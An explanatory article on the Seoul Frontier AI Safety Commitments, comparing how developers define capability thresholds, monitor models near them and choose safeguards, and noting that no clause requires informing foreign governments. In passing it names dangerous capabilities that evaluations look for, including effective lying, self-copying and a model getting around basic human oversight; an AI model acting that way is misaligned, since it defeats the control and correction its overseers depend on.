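# The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments: Capability Thresholds and the Missing Duty to Inform Foreign Governments

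## What was agreed in Seoul in May 2024

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are voluntary promises that sixteen AI developers made on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, which South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted. Each company promised to define the point at which a risk from its models would become intolerable, and to set out what it would do if a model reached that point. No clause strictly requires a developer to tell any government, home or foreign, that this has happened. Developers should share what they cannot publish with "trusted actors", including their home government (the government of the country where they have their headquarters), but only "as appropriate".

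On 7 August 2026 OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then an unreleased model, had reached the level it labels Critical for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help. On 1 September OpenAI told reporters that Astra had reached the Critical level, the first model to do so, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). In the August post the company promised to test the model with "relevant government agencies", without naming a country. Any government could read the post, but only because OpenAI chose to publish it. Such a model concerns nearly every country, because hospitals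 and power companies almost everywhere run vulnerable software.

### Frontier AI and its dangerous capabilities

The Seoul text defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A model therefore stops counting as frontier AI once much better ones appear. This definition is narrower than the one governments had used six months earlier in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which also included some specialised systems with harmful capabilities. For example, a program that only designs proteins could have counted in 2023 but does not count under the Seoul commitments.

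Developers test these models for dangerous capabilities because nobody can reliably foresee them. A model's abilities come from training on very large amounts of data, not from a developer programming each one. The governments at Bletchley acknowledged that these capabilities are not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict. In *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), the UK government said that people often discover what a system can do only after its release, when millions already use it.

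Testing takes two main forms. In a model evaluation, testers set the model fixed tasks and score the results; in red teaming, they act as adversaries and try to get something harmful out of it. The UK government's examples of what to look for included code that exploits software vulnerabilities, help with troubleshooting the production of a biological weapon, effective lying, and a model's ability to copy itself onto other computers and run there. Some tests involve human subjects. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, describes "uplift trials" that Anthropic, another American developer, ran to see how much access to its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped novices with biological tasks. Testing before release also matters because an unreleased model can do harm if somebody steals its weights, the numbers that make up the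 trained model.

A test result is of little use unless the developer has decided beforehand which result would matter. A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, that would matter if a model reached it. One of OpenAI's thresholds, for example, is meaningful help to a novice in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Developers publish their thresholds in a safety framework, along with their tests, safeguards and rules for deciding whether to go on. Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. The first safety framework appeared in September 2023, before the Seoul commitments, though only a few companies followed the practice at the time.

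### From Bletchley to Seoul

The idea of setting thresholds in advance reached the summits through the British government, which published *Emerging processes* on 27 October 2023, five days before the first AI Safety Summit opened at Bletchley Park in England. It listed practices for companies to consider, including much of what the companies later accepted in Seoul: thresholds set in advance, safeguards tied to each threshold, a reassessment of the residual risk (the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place), and preparations to pause.

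The UK government suggested that a developer should inform "relevant government authorities" when a model meets a risk threshold, and again before deployment, once it has applied its safeguards and reassessed the risk. The companies did not accept this step in Seoul. The government defined such an authority as a national body or an intergovernmental organisation with a mandate to receive the information, and did not limit the term to the developer's own country. *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, a UK government press release of the same day, listed "who is notified if these risks are found" among the things a company would decide in advance.

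The government's October 2023 paper explicitly included a notification step, but this was never a rule. The government presented the whole paper as a point of reference and mandated none of it. It also admitted that the right national and international bodies to receive such reports were still under discussion, which limited what companies could share even where sharing was desirable. The Seoul commitments, made seven months later, contain no equivalent step.

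At the Bletchley summit on 1 and 2 November 2023, all 28 countries present, including China, and the European Union joined the Bletchley Declaration, which described many AI risks as "inherently international in nature". On the second day, a smaller group met without China: ten countries, the EU and a handful of leading developers. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records the group's conclusions. Governments would see to the external testing of models developed in their own countries, and they planned to share the outcomes with other countries where a model "will be deployed", if they could do so safely, securely and appropriately. Under that plan, states rather than companies would warn foreign governments.

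To help carry out the testing, the UK launched an AI safety institute, a public body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Other countries set up their own, and several of these institutes have since changed their names. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), several participants thought voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal footing. The summary also records a suggestion that models beyond certain capability thresholds should have to be proven safe before deployment. Participants agreed to return to these questions at the next summits, in South Korea and France.

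The voluntary approach already had a patchy record when the Seoul summit opened. Four major developers had agreed at Bletchley to give access to their models for testing before release. In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of them had yet to do so. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cited that report.

### What the companies promised

The full text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), is about two pages long. It has a preamble, eight numbered commitments under three "outcomes", and a few definitions at the end.

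Five of the eight commitments fall under the first outcome, managing risk. Signatories agree to assess the risks of their models across the whole life cycle (I), set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated (II), and explain how safeguards will keep risks within those thresholds (III). They also agree to set out what they will do if a model meets or exceeds a threshold, which in the extreme means not developing or deploying it (IV), and to keep investing in their ability to do all this (V). The second outcome, accountability, has one commitment, which is to support the first five with internal governance, assigned roles and sufficient resources (VI). The third outcome, transparency, has two. Signatories agree to publish how they are carrying out the other commitments, except for risky or commercially sensitive details (VII), and to explain "how, if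 at all" outsiders such as governments take part in assessing their models and their conduct (VIII).

The preamble describes the commitments as voluntary, and nothing later in the text makes them binding. No body checks compliance, and there is no penalty for breaking a commitment and no procedure for handling complaints or removing a signatory. Companies may change their approach as the science develops, provided they explain the change publicly. The only firm deadline was for signatories to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, which was held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025.

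In the UK government's press release of 21 May 2024, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but added that a voluntary commitment "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI expected the Seoul commitments to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. The Star Tribune compared them with the "lofty-sounding but non-binding" safeguards that some of the same firms had accepted at the White House a year before. When Computer Weekly asked the British technology ministry when it would push for mandatory commitments, the ministry replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

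The public judgement Garfinkel had in mind puts real pressure on companies, but only over what the public can see. Anyone can notice that a company has published no safety framework, but outsiders cannot see a worrying test result that the company keeps to itself, and a foreign government would want exactly that information.

### Who signed

The sixteen original signatories came from six countries; TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit* lists them by nationality. On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit, the British government added more organisations to its official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified four newcomers that day. METR also counts sixteen companies plus four, for a total of twenty, and the official page showed no later change as of June 2026.

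| Home country | Signed on 21 May 2024 | Added by 7 February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| China | Zhipu.ai | 01.AI, MiniMax |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | – |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | – |
| Canada | Cohere | – |
| France | Mistral AI | – |

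The British government made much of the names from outside the West, and with some reason. Zhipu.ai, a developer of large language models with backing from Alibaba companies and Tencent, was the only Chinese company on the first list. The two organisations from the Emirates are G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research body whose chief executive used the announcement to restate its commitment to open-sourcing its language models. (*Emerging processes* had warned that a developer cannot recall a model once it has open-sourced it.)

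This spread of nationalities matters for disclosure because the commitments single out each company's home government. That is the United States for OpenAI, China for Zhipu.ai and the United Arab Emirates for G42. Under the text, an American official has no better claim to hear about a Chinese model than a Chinese official has to hear about Astra. The United Kingdom co-hosted the summit but is not the home government of any of the twenty companies, if London-based Google DeepMind is counted under its American parent, as it is in the text.

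In December 2025, ten months after the deadline to publish, METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, included frameworks from twelve of the twenty signatories. It had none from Mistral AI, Inflection AI, the Technology Innovation Institute or the three Chinese signatories. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices instead, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

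### What the governments agreed

The Seoul commitments are promises made by companies. The British and South Korean governments secured and announced them, but no state is a signatory. Governments adopted separate texts at the same summit, which are easily confused with the company commitments. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by the Australian government, contains all of the government texts.

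Leaders of ten countries and the EU, the same group that had met on the second day at Bletchley, agreed the Seoul Declaration on 21 May. It refers to the company text only once, where the leaders "note the Frontier AI Safety Commitments", which is about the weakest acknowledgement diplomatic language allows. An annex on cooperation in AI safety science comes closer to addressing disclosure. It lists steps these governments "may" take, including sharing information about models, "including their capabilities, limitations, and risks as appropriate". This wording is optional and covers only what governments share with one another, so it places no duty on a developer.

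In the Seoul Ministerial Statement of 22 May, 27 countries and the EU planned to work on shared thresholds for severe risk. Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, said in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* that companies would set the thresholds of risk beyond which they would not release a model, and that countries would together set the thresholds at which risks become severe. China took part in the discussions in person but is not listed among those who agreed the statement. So a Chinese developer had accepted the companies' commitments, while its government had joined neither the Declaration nor the Ministerial Statement.

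Of the 27 countries behind the Ministerial Statement, only Canada, France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United States are home to a developer that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The other 22, including Germany, India, Japan and Nigeria, planned to help decide when a model's risks are severe, but the commitments did not require any developer to tell them when a model had reached that point.

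## How developers must define intolerable risk

Under Commitment II, each developer decides for itself where a model's risk becomes intolerable. In the text that AGORA reproduces, two of the commitment's five sentences use "will". Signatories will set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and they will assess whether a model has breached those thresholds, which includes monitoring how close it has come. The other three sentences use "should". Developers should define their thresholds with input from trusted actors, including their home government "as appropriate", and align them with relevant international agreements to which that government is a party. They should also explain how they decided on the thresholds and give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose intolerable risk. A company that publishes thresholds and tests its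 models against them has therefore met the "will" requirements, even if it consulted nobody and explained very little.

The words "unless adequately mitigated" make it harder to say what counts as a breach. Suppose a model can help a novice build a weapon, but its developer has added filters that reliably block such requests. The model has crossed a threshold defined by capability, but not one defined by the risk that remains with the filters in place. The definition at the end of the Seoul text permits both kinds of threshold, since thresholds can rest on model capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place, the setting in which the model is used, or other relevant factors.

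Companies have used most of this freedom. OpenAI defines its thresholds by what a model can do. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers models from its Google DeepMind laboratory, combines capability with an estimate of expected harm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists "capability or usage" thresholds, one of which concerns AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. An unchanged model could cross that threshold if its developer gave it more to do.

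The definition ends with the sentence "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but it does not specify who should be able to make that assessment. Nearly any wording meets this requirement if the developer's own staff are enough, but the comparisons below suggest that few of the published thresholds meet it if an outside expert or a foreign government should be able to reach the same answer.

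The clause on international agreements has a similar gap because it does not name any. For biological and chemical weapons, the obvious candidates are the two conventions that ban them, and all six of the signatories' home countries belong to both. But a ban on weapons does not settle how much help from a language model is too much. Shared thresholds would come closer to settling it. According to the UK government, the governments that planned in Seoul to work on them had these weapons in mind.

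### Each company draws its own line

Under the Seoul text, no outside body approves a threshold before a developer adopts it, and companies use different methods to set one. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the threat models, the specific routes to severe harm from which the thresholds follow. Google identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then defines each threshold as the minimum capabilities a model would need to do so. Meta, in the framework that METR excerpted in December 2025, considers how far a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of the company's catastrophic scenarios. Read literally, that makes Meta's threshold depend on competitors' models, since a model does not uniquely enable an attack that another company's model would enable equally well.

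The companies also set thresholds for different dangers, though METR found three in most of the frameworks: help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Google adds a threshold for harmful manipulation, which it calls exploratory, and Magic, a developer of coding models, adds one for models that can copy themselves and keep running on their own. Google's threshold for weapons of mass destruction covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, while OpenAI's covers only biological and chemical threats. Anthropic's thresholds covered all four kinds in the version METR compared, but the 2026 version covers only chemical and biological weapons.

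METR counted capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks on its December 2025 list, all but those of Naver, Cohere and Nvidia. A year and a half after Seoul, fewer than half of the twenty signatories therefore had a framework with capability thresholds on that list. In its first comparison, in August 2024, METR had found such thresholds in all three frameworks it studied.

The three companies without capability thresholds have not necessarily broken Commitment II, because a threshold may be based on something other than capabilities. Nvidia, for instance, sorts models into risk categories by their capabilities, intended use and degree of autonomy. Cohere's case is harder to defend because its framework deals with malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outcomes and insecure code, which are real harms but mostly not the severe, large-scale risks that the other companies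 address.

A count of this kind also treats vague and precise thresholds alike. One passage in G42's framework sets the threshold where an AI's capabilities "could facilitate biological security threats", which might describe any model that knows some microbiology. Another is much more precise and refers to enabling a person with only introductory experience of biology to develop a biological weapon. METR's count gives G42 the same single mark for both.

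### Three thresholds for biological weapons

Biological weapons are the best subject for a close comparison because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have a threshold for them and seem to describe the same worry, that a model might let people without specialist training do what only specialists can do now. Google published version 3.1 of its framework on 17 April 2026, and version 3.4 of Anthropic's took effect on 8 July 2026. OpenAI's wording comes from version 2 of its Preparedness Framework. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting that document, much of which dates to 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

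| | OpenAI: "High" | Anthropic: non-novel weapons | Google: "CBRN uplift level 1" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | "Novices", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering | "Low to medium resourced actors" |
| How much help | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to succeed | Enough to "significantly help" them | "Uplift in reference scenarios" |
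| To do what | Create the threat | Create or obtain the weapon, and deploy it | Develop, prepare or carry out the threat |
| Which weapons | Known biological or chemical threats | Chemical or biological weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats |
| How much harm | Not stated | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Compared with what | Tools available in 2021 | Not stated | A world without generative AI |

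In the first row, OpenAI and Anthropic describe a person by training, while Google does so by resources. A wealthy amateur and a penniless virologist would therefore be classified differently depending on which framework one applied. Both cases are plausible, because the people who might misuse a model vary in training and resources.

The thresholds also differ in what a model must help someone do. OpenAI's covers models that only help create a threat. Anthropic's refers to creating or obtaining a weapon "and" deploying it, so a model that helped a chemistry graduate make a toxic agent, but not disperse it, could cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Anthropic's. The same could happen with a weapon that might kill a few dozen people, because OpenAI sets no minimum scale, whereas Anthropic requires the potential for catastrophe and Google requires severe harm. Google's glossary does not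 define "severe".

OpenAI and Google both measure a model's help against a fixed point in the past, which makes their thresholds more robust. If they compared each new model with the tools available at the time of the test, each would add only a little, and many small increases could take the industry past a dangerous level without any developer reporting that it had crossed a threshold. Measuring against 2021, or against no generative AI at all, captures the total increase. Anthropic states no baseline for this threshold.

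Google's phrase "reference scenarios" is the hardest for an outsider to use. A reference scenario is presumably a standard account of how an attack would go, which testers use as a baseline to measure the difference a model makes. Google's framework does not describe these scenarios, so a reader cannot know how demanding they are.

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a higher threshold for new kinds of weapon, and their wording differs more here than at the lower threshold. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, comparable to a new agent in American health authorities' most dangerous class. It also reaches that level if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it can complete the whole process of making a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention.

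Anthropic's threshold depends on whether a model can replace scarce human expertise. It describes a well-resourced team, with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, that would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. With the model, the team could do without that specialist throughout the process, from designing the weapon to disseminating it. The weapon must be potentially capable of causing consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. Anthropic's description has no separate route for an automated laboratory, but its footnotes give figures for the money, the number of specialists and the scale of harm, which is about as close as any of the three companies comes to the "specific examples" in Commitment II.

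Other signatories set different thresholds. Magic's illustrative threshold is met when a non-expert can synthesise a viable pandemic agent with the model's help, a far more demanding test than "known biological or chemical threats". Microsoft has four levels, and a model reaches the third, High, if it gives meaningful help to someone with a scientific education in making a known weapon. OpenAI also uses the label High for roughly the same ability, but a government official could not rely on the two companies' labels matching, because Microsoft's Critical level includes help for people with low skills, and OpenAI's does not concern them.

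### A number instead of a judgement

No single test can show that a model has crossed these biological thresholds, because someone has to judge whether its help was "meaningful" or "significant". Part of Magic's policy instead uses a numerical trigger, a score of 50% on LiveCodeBench, a public set of programming problems. METR notes that Magic and xAI rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks, unlike most of the other companies.

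The Seoul definition requires a threshold that can be assessed, and a numerical trigger meets that requirement far better than a qualitative description does. Two testers who run the same model on the same problems under the same conditions should get nearly the same result, and a third party with access to the model could check that result without knowing about the company's internal deliberations.

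However, the score measures programming ability rather than the risk of harm. Magic treated a score of 50% on a set of programming exercises as a sign that its models were becoming capable enough in general to need proper tests for dangerous abilities. It had committed to developing those tests before it deployed frontier coding models. The 50% mark is therefore a trigger for testing, and the intolerable-risk threshold itself still needs a description in words. A developer could also stay under such a mark by accident, with a model that is poor at programming exercises but good at virology.

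Microsoft defends its qualitative thresholds as more flexible while the science is young. Anthropic goes further and writes that it cannot yet specify in great detail in advance which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. This is candid, and probably true of every developer. But it means that readers of the policy can see how the danger is described without being able to tell beforehand which result would count as reaching it.

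The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which METR excerpts, is stricter than the Seoul text. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers in terms of model capabilities, and must keep at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. Commitment II does not address what happens when a model passes its developer's highest threshold and no further threshold remains.

### Watching a model approach a threshold

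Commitment II includes monitoring how close a model is to a threshold, because a developer that only finds out after the model has crossed it has no time to prepare. Google has the most explicit system for this. Below each of its main thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, it sets an alert threshold that a model should reach slightly earlier.

Google starts with what it calls early warning evaluations, which test a model for the specific threats the company has identified. To avoid underestimating the model, testers try to give it the tools and computing power that a real user might add. If the results, together with expert opinion and other evidence, put the model past an alert threshold, Google assesses how far it is from the Critical Capability Level and prepares a response plan. Google leaves a margin between the alert threshold and the critical level so that a model, or an improved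 version of it, does not pass the critical level before the next full assessment. If progress is so fast that the margin no longer looks sufficient, Google may run the tests more often or move the alert threshold.

Google's response plan may also include updating the alert threshold if Google judges that the risks are still acceptable and the model remains far from the critical level. This is reasonable when an alert has gone off too early. But it also means that an alert may lead to no change an outsider would notice, especially since the framework does not give the alert values.

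In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) sharpened its Critical Capability Levels to identify the threats that need the strictest treatment. In April 2026, Google added Tracked Capability Levels, which are thresholds for some less severe harms. For weapons of mass destruction, the tracked and critical levels have the same actors and reference scenarios but differ in the outcome. The tracked level concerns a material risk of attacks that could cause "significant but not severe harm".

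A model that reaches a Tracked Capability Level already poses a risk worth treating, so the level is not strictly a measure of distance to the critical level, as an alert threshold is. But in the weapons domain the tracked and critical levels lie on one scale, so the tracked level also marks progress toward the critical one, and its definition is published, unlike those of the alert thresholds. For cyberattacks and manipulation, Google has no tracked level, only unpublished alert thresholds below the critical level.

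The other tracked level concerns a model's ability to understand its own situation and get around basic oversight. A model reaches it when Google "cannot rule out" that the model would significantly undermine human control without further precautions, so doubt is enough even if no test has proved the ability. OpenAI's August announcement about Astra rested on the same kind of doubt, and more than three weeks passed before OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the crossing based on further evidence and evaluations. The Seoul text has no term for a model in the position Astra was in during those weeks, somewhere between approaching a threshold and having crossed it.

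OpenAI's two levels themselves give a rough indication of how close a model is to intolerable risk. The High level for cybersecurity covers models that can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and use of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. The Decoder's *OpenAI's upcoming Codex update will hit the company's "High" cybersecurity risk level* reported the company's early 2026 announcement that new features for its coding model would reach High for the first time. Anyone who followed these announcements could see that OpenAI's models were moving up the scale and that only one level remained.

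In its first policy, of September 2023, Anthropic tried to quantify the margin by including a safety buffer meant to hold while the scale of its models grew sixfold. A year later, it conceded in its online log of policy versions (Anthropic, 2026) that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish that buffer. It had relied on observation and rough estimates because its techniques could not predict the margin with confidence. It also lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, to avoid rushed testing. Other developers may face the same problem, because monitoring how close a model is to a threshold requires some idea of how quickly abilities grow with scale.

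### When informed judges disagree about a crossing

The threshold for automated AI research shows how much judgement it can take to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, even when the company has defined it carefully. The worry is that AI systems could speed up their own improvement until every other danger arrives faster than anyone can prepare for it. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, but added that ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

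Anthropic's new policy of 24 February described AI that would compress two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers. Doubling productivity is a much lower threshold, because twice the effort does not necessarily bring results twice as fast. In April Anthropic clarified that it meant the rate at which capabilities improve.

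Under version 3.4, Anthropic considers the threshold met in either of two situations. In the first, its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. In the second, the company observes or expects a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities improve, the automation of research plausibly accounts for much of the doubling, and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. In Anthropic's example of such a doubling, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate would fit two normal years of progress into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

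This is more exact than anything in the biological thresholds, yet it did not prevent disagreement. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), Anthropic shared a private version of its August risk report and much other non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A foreign government with no access would be unlikely to assess the evidence more reliably than METR, which had unusually deep access and still read it differently from the developer.

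Five days later Anthropic changed its position. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company stated in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The day before, it had written in the safety documentation for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

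But they fit awkwardly with Commitment II, which concerns the severe risks posed by "a model or system". Anthropic had announced that a threshold had been crossed without naming a model that had crossed it. A rule requiring developers to report each model that breaches a threshold might not have applied to the announcement.

A model reaches Google's first threshold for research when it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and AI progress has substantially accelerated as a result. Google gives no figure for "substantially", and the acceleration must already have happened. A company in Anthropic's position that expected a doubling but had not yet observed it would therefore have met Anthropic's threshold but had nothing to report under Google's.

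### How the frameworks score as a whole

One group of researchers has tried to measure how much the frameworks commit companies to. They assessed twelve frameworks, the same number METR compared, against 65 criteria adapted from established risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall under four headings: how a company identifies risks, analyses and evaluates them, treats them, and governs the whole process. Some criteria carry more weight than others in the overall percentage.

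The scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. The researchers also calculated that a company would score 54% if it adopted every leading practice found among the twelve, which would still miss nearly half of what they looked for. The gap between that figure and Anthropic's score shows that the best practices are scattered among the companies, so any of them could improve a great deal by copying what its competitors already do.

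The researchers scored published commitments, and a developer may do more or less in practice than it promises, so a score of 18% does not mean that a company manages 18% of its risks. The totals depend on weights that reflect a judgement about what matters, and they cover more than thresholds. The researchers acknowledge that the standard is severe, since aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods, and that low scores may be natural in a field this young.

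The researchers found the commitments so vague that it is difficult to predict what a company will decide, judge whether its planned responses are adequate, or determine whether it has kept its word. This vagueness is understandable in a young field, but it still makes it hard for anyone who relies on the frameworks, such as an official in another country, to tell whether a model has become dangerous.

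Companies also keep revising their thresholds, so any comparison soon becomes outdated. According to the contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the company had updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons since its previous report. Such changes may well be improvements, but they mean that a company reporting "no threshold crossed" in both spring and autumn can be using different thresholds each time.

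### Similar models, different reports

If OpenAI trained another model with Astra's cybersecurity abilities, it would report that the model had crossed a threshold, as it did for Astra. Google would first have to judge whether such a model's help with high-impact attacks added to the expected harm "at severe scale". Anthropic's table of thresholds has no row for cyberattacks, although METR listed cyber operations among the dangers covered by the company's 2025 policy. Anthropic might well describe such a model's abilities in other documents, but the table contains no cyber threshold for it to cross.

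The Seoul commitments allow all three outcomes. Any duty to notify governments of a crossed threshold would differ between companies in the same ways if it relied on each company's own thresholds. It would also fall most heavily on the developers with the lowest and most clearly defined thresholds. A company that wanted to avoid the attention could raise a threshold, replace a number with a qualitative description, or leave a subject out. Ordinary differences in drafting have the same effect, even if no company has done this deliberately.

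A foreign government therefore cannot easily interpret a developer's silence. The company's models may be harmless, they may be dangerous but still below an unusually high threshold, or the company may have no threshold for that danger. A report that a model has crossed a threshold is more informative, but only to an official who knows which version of which framework the company applied. To compare such reports across companies, governments would need at least one definition of a dangerous capability that every developer had to use.

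## What developers must do when a threshold is reached

Under the Seoul commitments, a developer may release a model that has crossed one of its capability thresholds if it judges that its safeguards reduce the risk enough. Commitments III and IV describe how the developer should make that judgement and what it should do if the safeguards fall short.

In the text that AGORA reproduces, when a test indicates that a model's risks meet or exceed a threshold, the developer applies safeguards, which it chooses by methods it has explained under Commitment III. It then judges the residual risk, and under Commitment IV it continues to develop or deploy the model only if that risk would stay below the threshold. If no safeguards can bring the risk below the threshold, the developer must not develop or deploy the model at all.

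Suppose a model can help a novice make a known biological weapon. The developer trains the model to refuse such requests, adds a filter to catch the ones it fails to refuse, and pays experts to try to get past both. If the experts almost never succeed, the developer may conclude that very few novices would get real help, and release the model. Doing so does not violate the commitments, even though the model still has the dangerous ability.

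Commitment IV leaves the judgement about safeguards to the developers, who may continue "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". No outside body has to agree, so a developer that sincerely overestimates its safeguards can continue without breaking the commitment. Commitment I suggests that developers consider evaluations by independent testers and home governments, but only "as appropriate".

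The sequence is harder to apply while the safeguards are unfinished. Read strictly, Commitment IV would bar any further work on a model whose risk is above the threshold. But Commitment III mentions modifying a system's behaviour as a safeguard, which usually requires more training. The words "would stay below" can resolve this conflict, since they allow a developer to continue if it expects the finished safeguards to keep the risk below the threshold, but the developer could then continue for a long time based on that expectation.

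### Safeguards and security

Commitment III gives changes to a system's behaviour and "robust security controls for unreleased model weights" as examples of safeguards. The other safeguards depend on the security of the weights because, as Google points out, anyone who obtains a model's weights may be able to remove its safeguards. All twelve frameworks in METR's December 2025 comparison included safeguards for deployment, and all but Naver's included protection for the weights.

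Google recommends a security level for each critical threshold, using a scale from RAND, an American research organisation. For weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation it recommends "2+", which is meant to stop insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. It recommends level 3 for models that have substantially accelerated AI progress, and level 4 for models that could replace any Google team working on AI capabilities. Google acknowledges that states might want to steal a model that greatly helps with cyberattacks. But it expects automated defences and social adaptation to limit the damage, so it thinks the harm to innovation from stronger protection is probably unjustified. A foreign government might judge this differently, because its own country could be the target.

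### How Google decides that a risk is acceptable

Under its April 2026 framework, Google considers a model's risk acceptable if the model has reached none of the framework's thresholds. If a model has reached a misuse threshold, Google requires adequate security for the model's weights. Before releasing the model outside the company, it also requires safeguards that reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. For a critical threshold, staff must also write a safety case, which is a structured argument that the risk has fallen far enough. An internal governance body must accept the safety case before the release.

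The safeguards condition does not apply to further development or internal use. Google's employees may therefore work with a model that can help with weapons before its safeguards are ready, as long as its weights are secure. Google considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient protection against misuse by insiders. This policy seems compatible with Commitment IV, because a well-guarded model that few people can use may pose little risk of misuse. For the thresholds on automated AI research, where the danger could arise inside the company, Google also requires safeguards before high-risk internal uses.

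One of Google's rules is harder to reconcile with Commitment IV. When Google judges whether the residual risk of misuse is acceptable, it may consider what other publicly available models can do and how well their developers have protected them. Google reasons that if similar models have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". This reasoning is sound within limits, since a criminal who could not use Google's model would use a similar one instead.

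Google decides whether a model has reached a misuse threshold by comparing it with a world without generative AI, but decides whether to release the model partly by comparing it with models already on the market. If a competitor releases a dangerous model with weak filters, Google's equally capable model still reaches the threshold, but Google can justify weaker safeguards for it. The next company can then cite both models to justify weaker safeguards of its own. Companies can therefore accept many small increases in risk one at a time, even though comparing each model with a world without generative AI keeps those increases from going unnoticed.

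Commitment IV compares the residual risk with a threshold and does not mention competitors. A company could take competitors' models into account when setting a threshold, because the Seoul definition allows thresholds to include "other relevant risk factors". Google has instead made competitors' models a reason to accept the risk from a model that has already reached a threshold.

Google also allows an exception for open release, in which anyone can download the weights. It may consider its security adequate if it judges that the benefits of open release outweigh the risks. Commitment IV, however, sets an upper limit on risk and does not provide for weighing risks against benefits.

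### OpenAI's two levels

OpenAI applies the sequence differently at its High and Critical levels. In the passages that METR quotes, a High model needs appropriate security controls during development, and before deployment it needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A Critical model, which has abilities that could create an unprecedented kind of threat, needs such safeguards during development too, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Astra therefore needed safeguards even before any decision to release it.

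OpenAI's High level shows what ordinarily happens after a model crosses a threshold. A late-2025 comparison of company frameworks by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, described how OpenAI handled GPT-5. The company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the reasoning version of the model had reached High. OpenAI added safeguards, outside testers tried to break them, and staff compiled a report on them. The company released the model without a halt.

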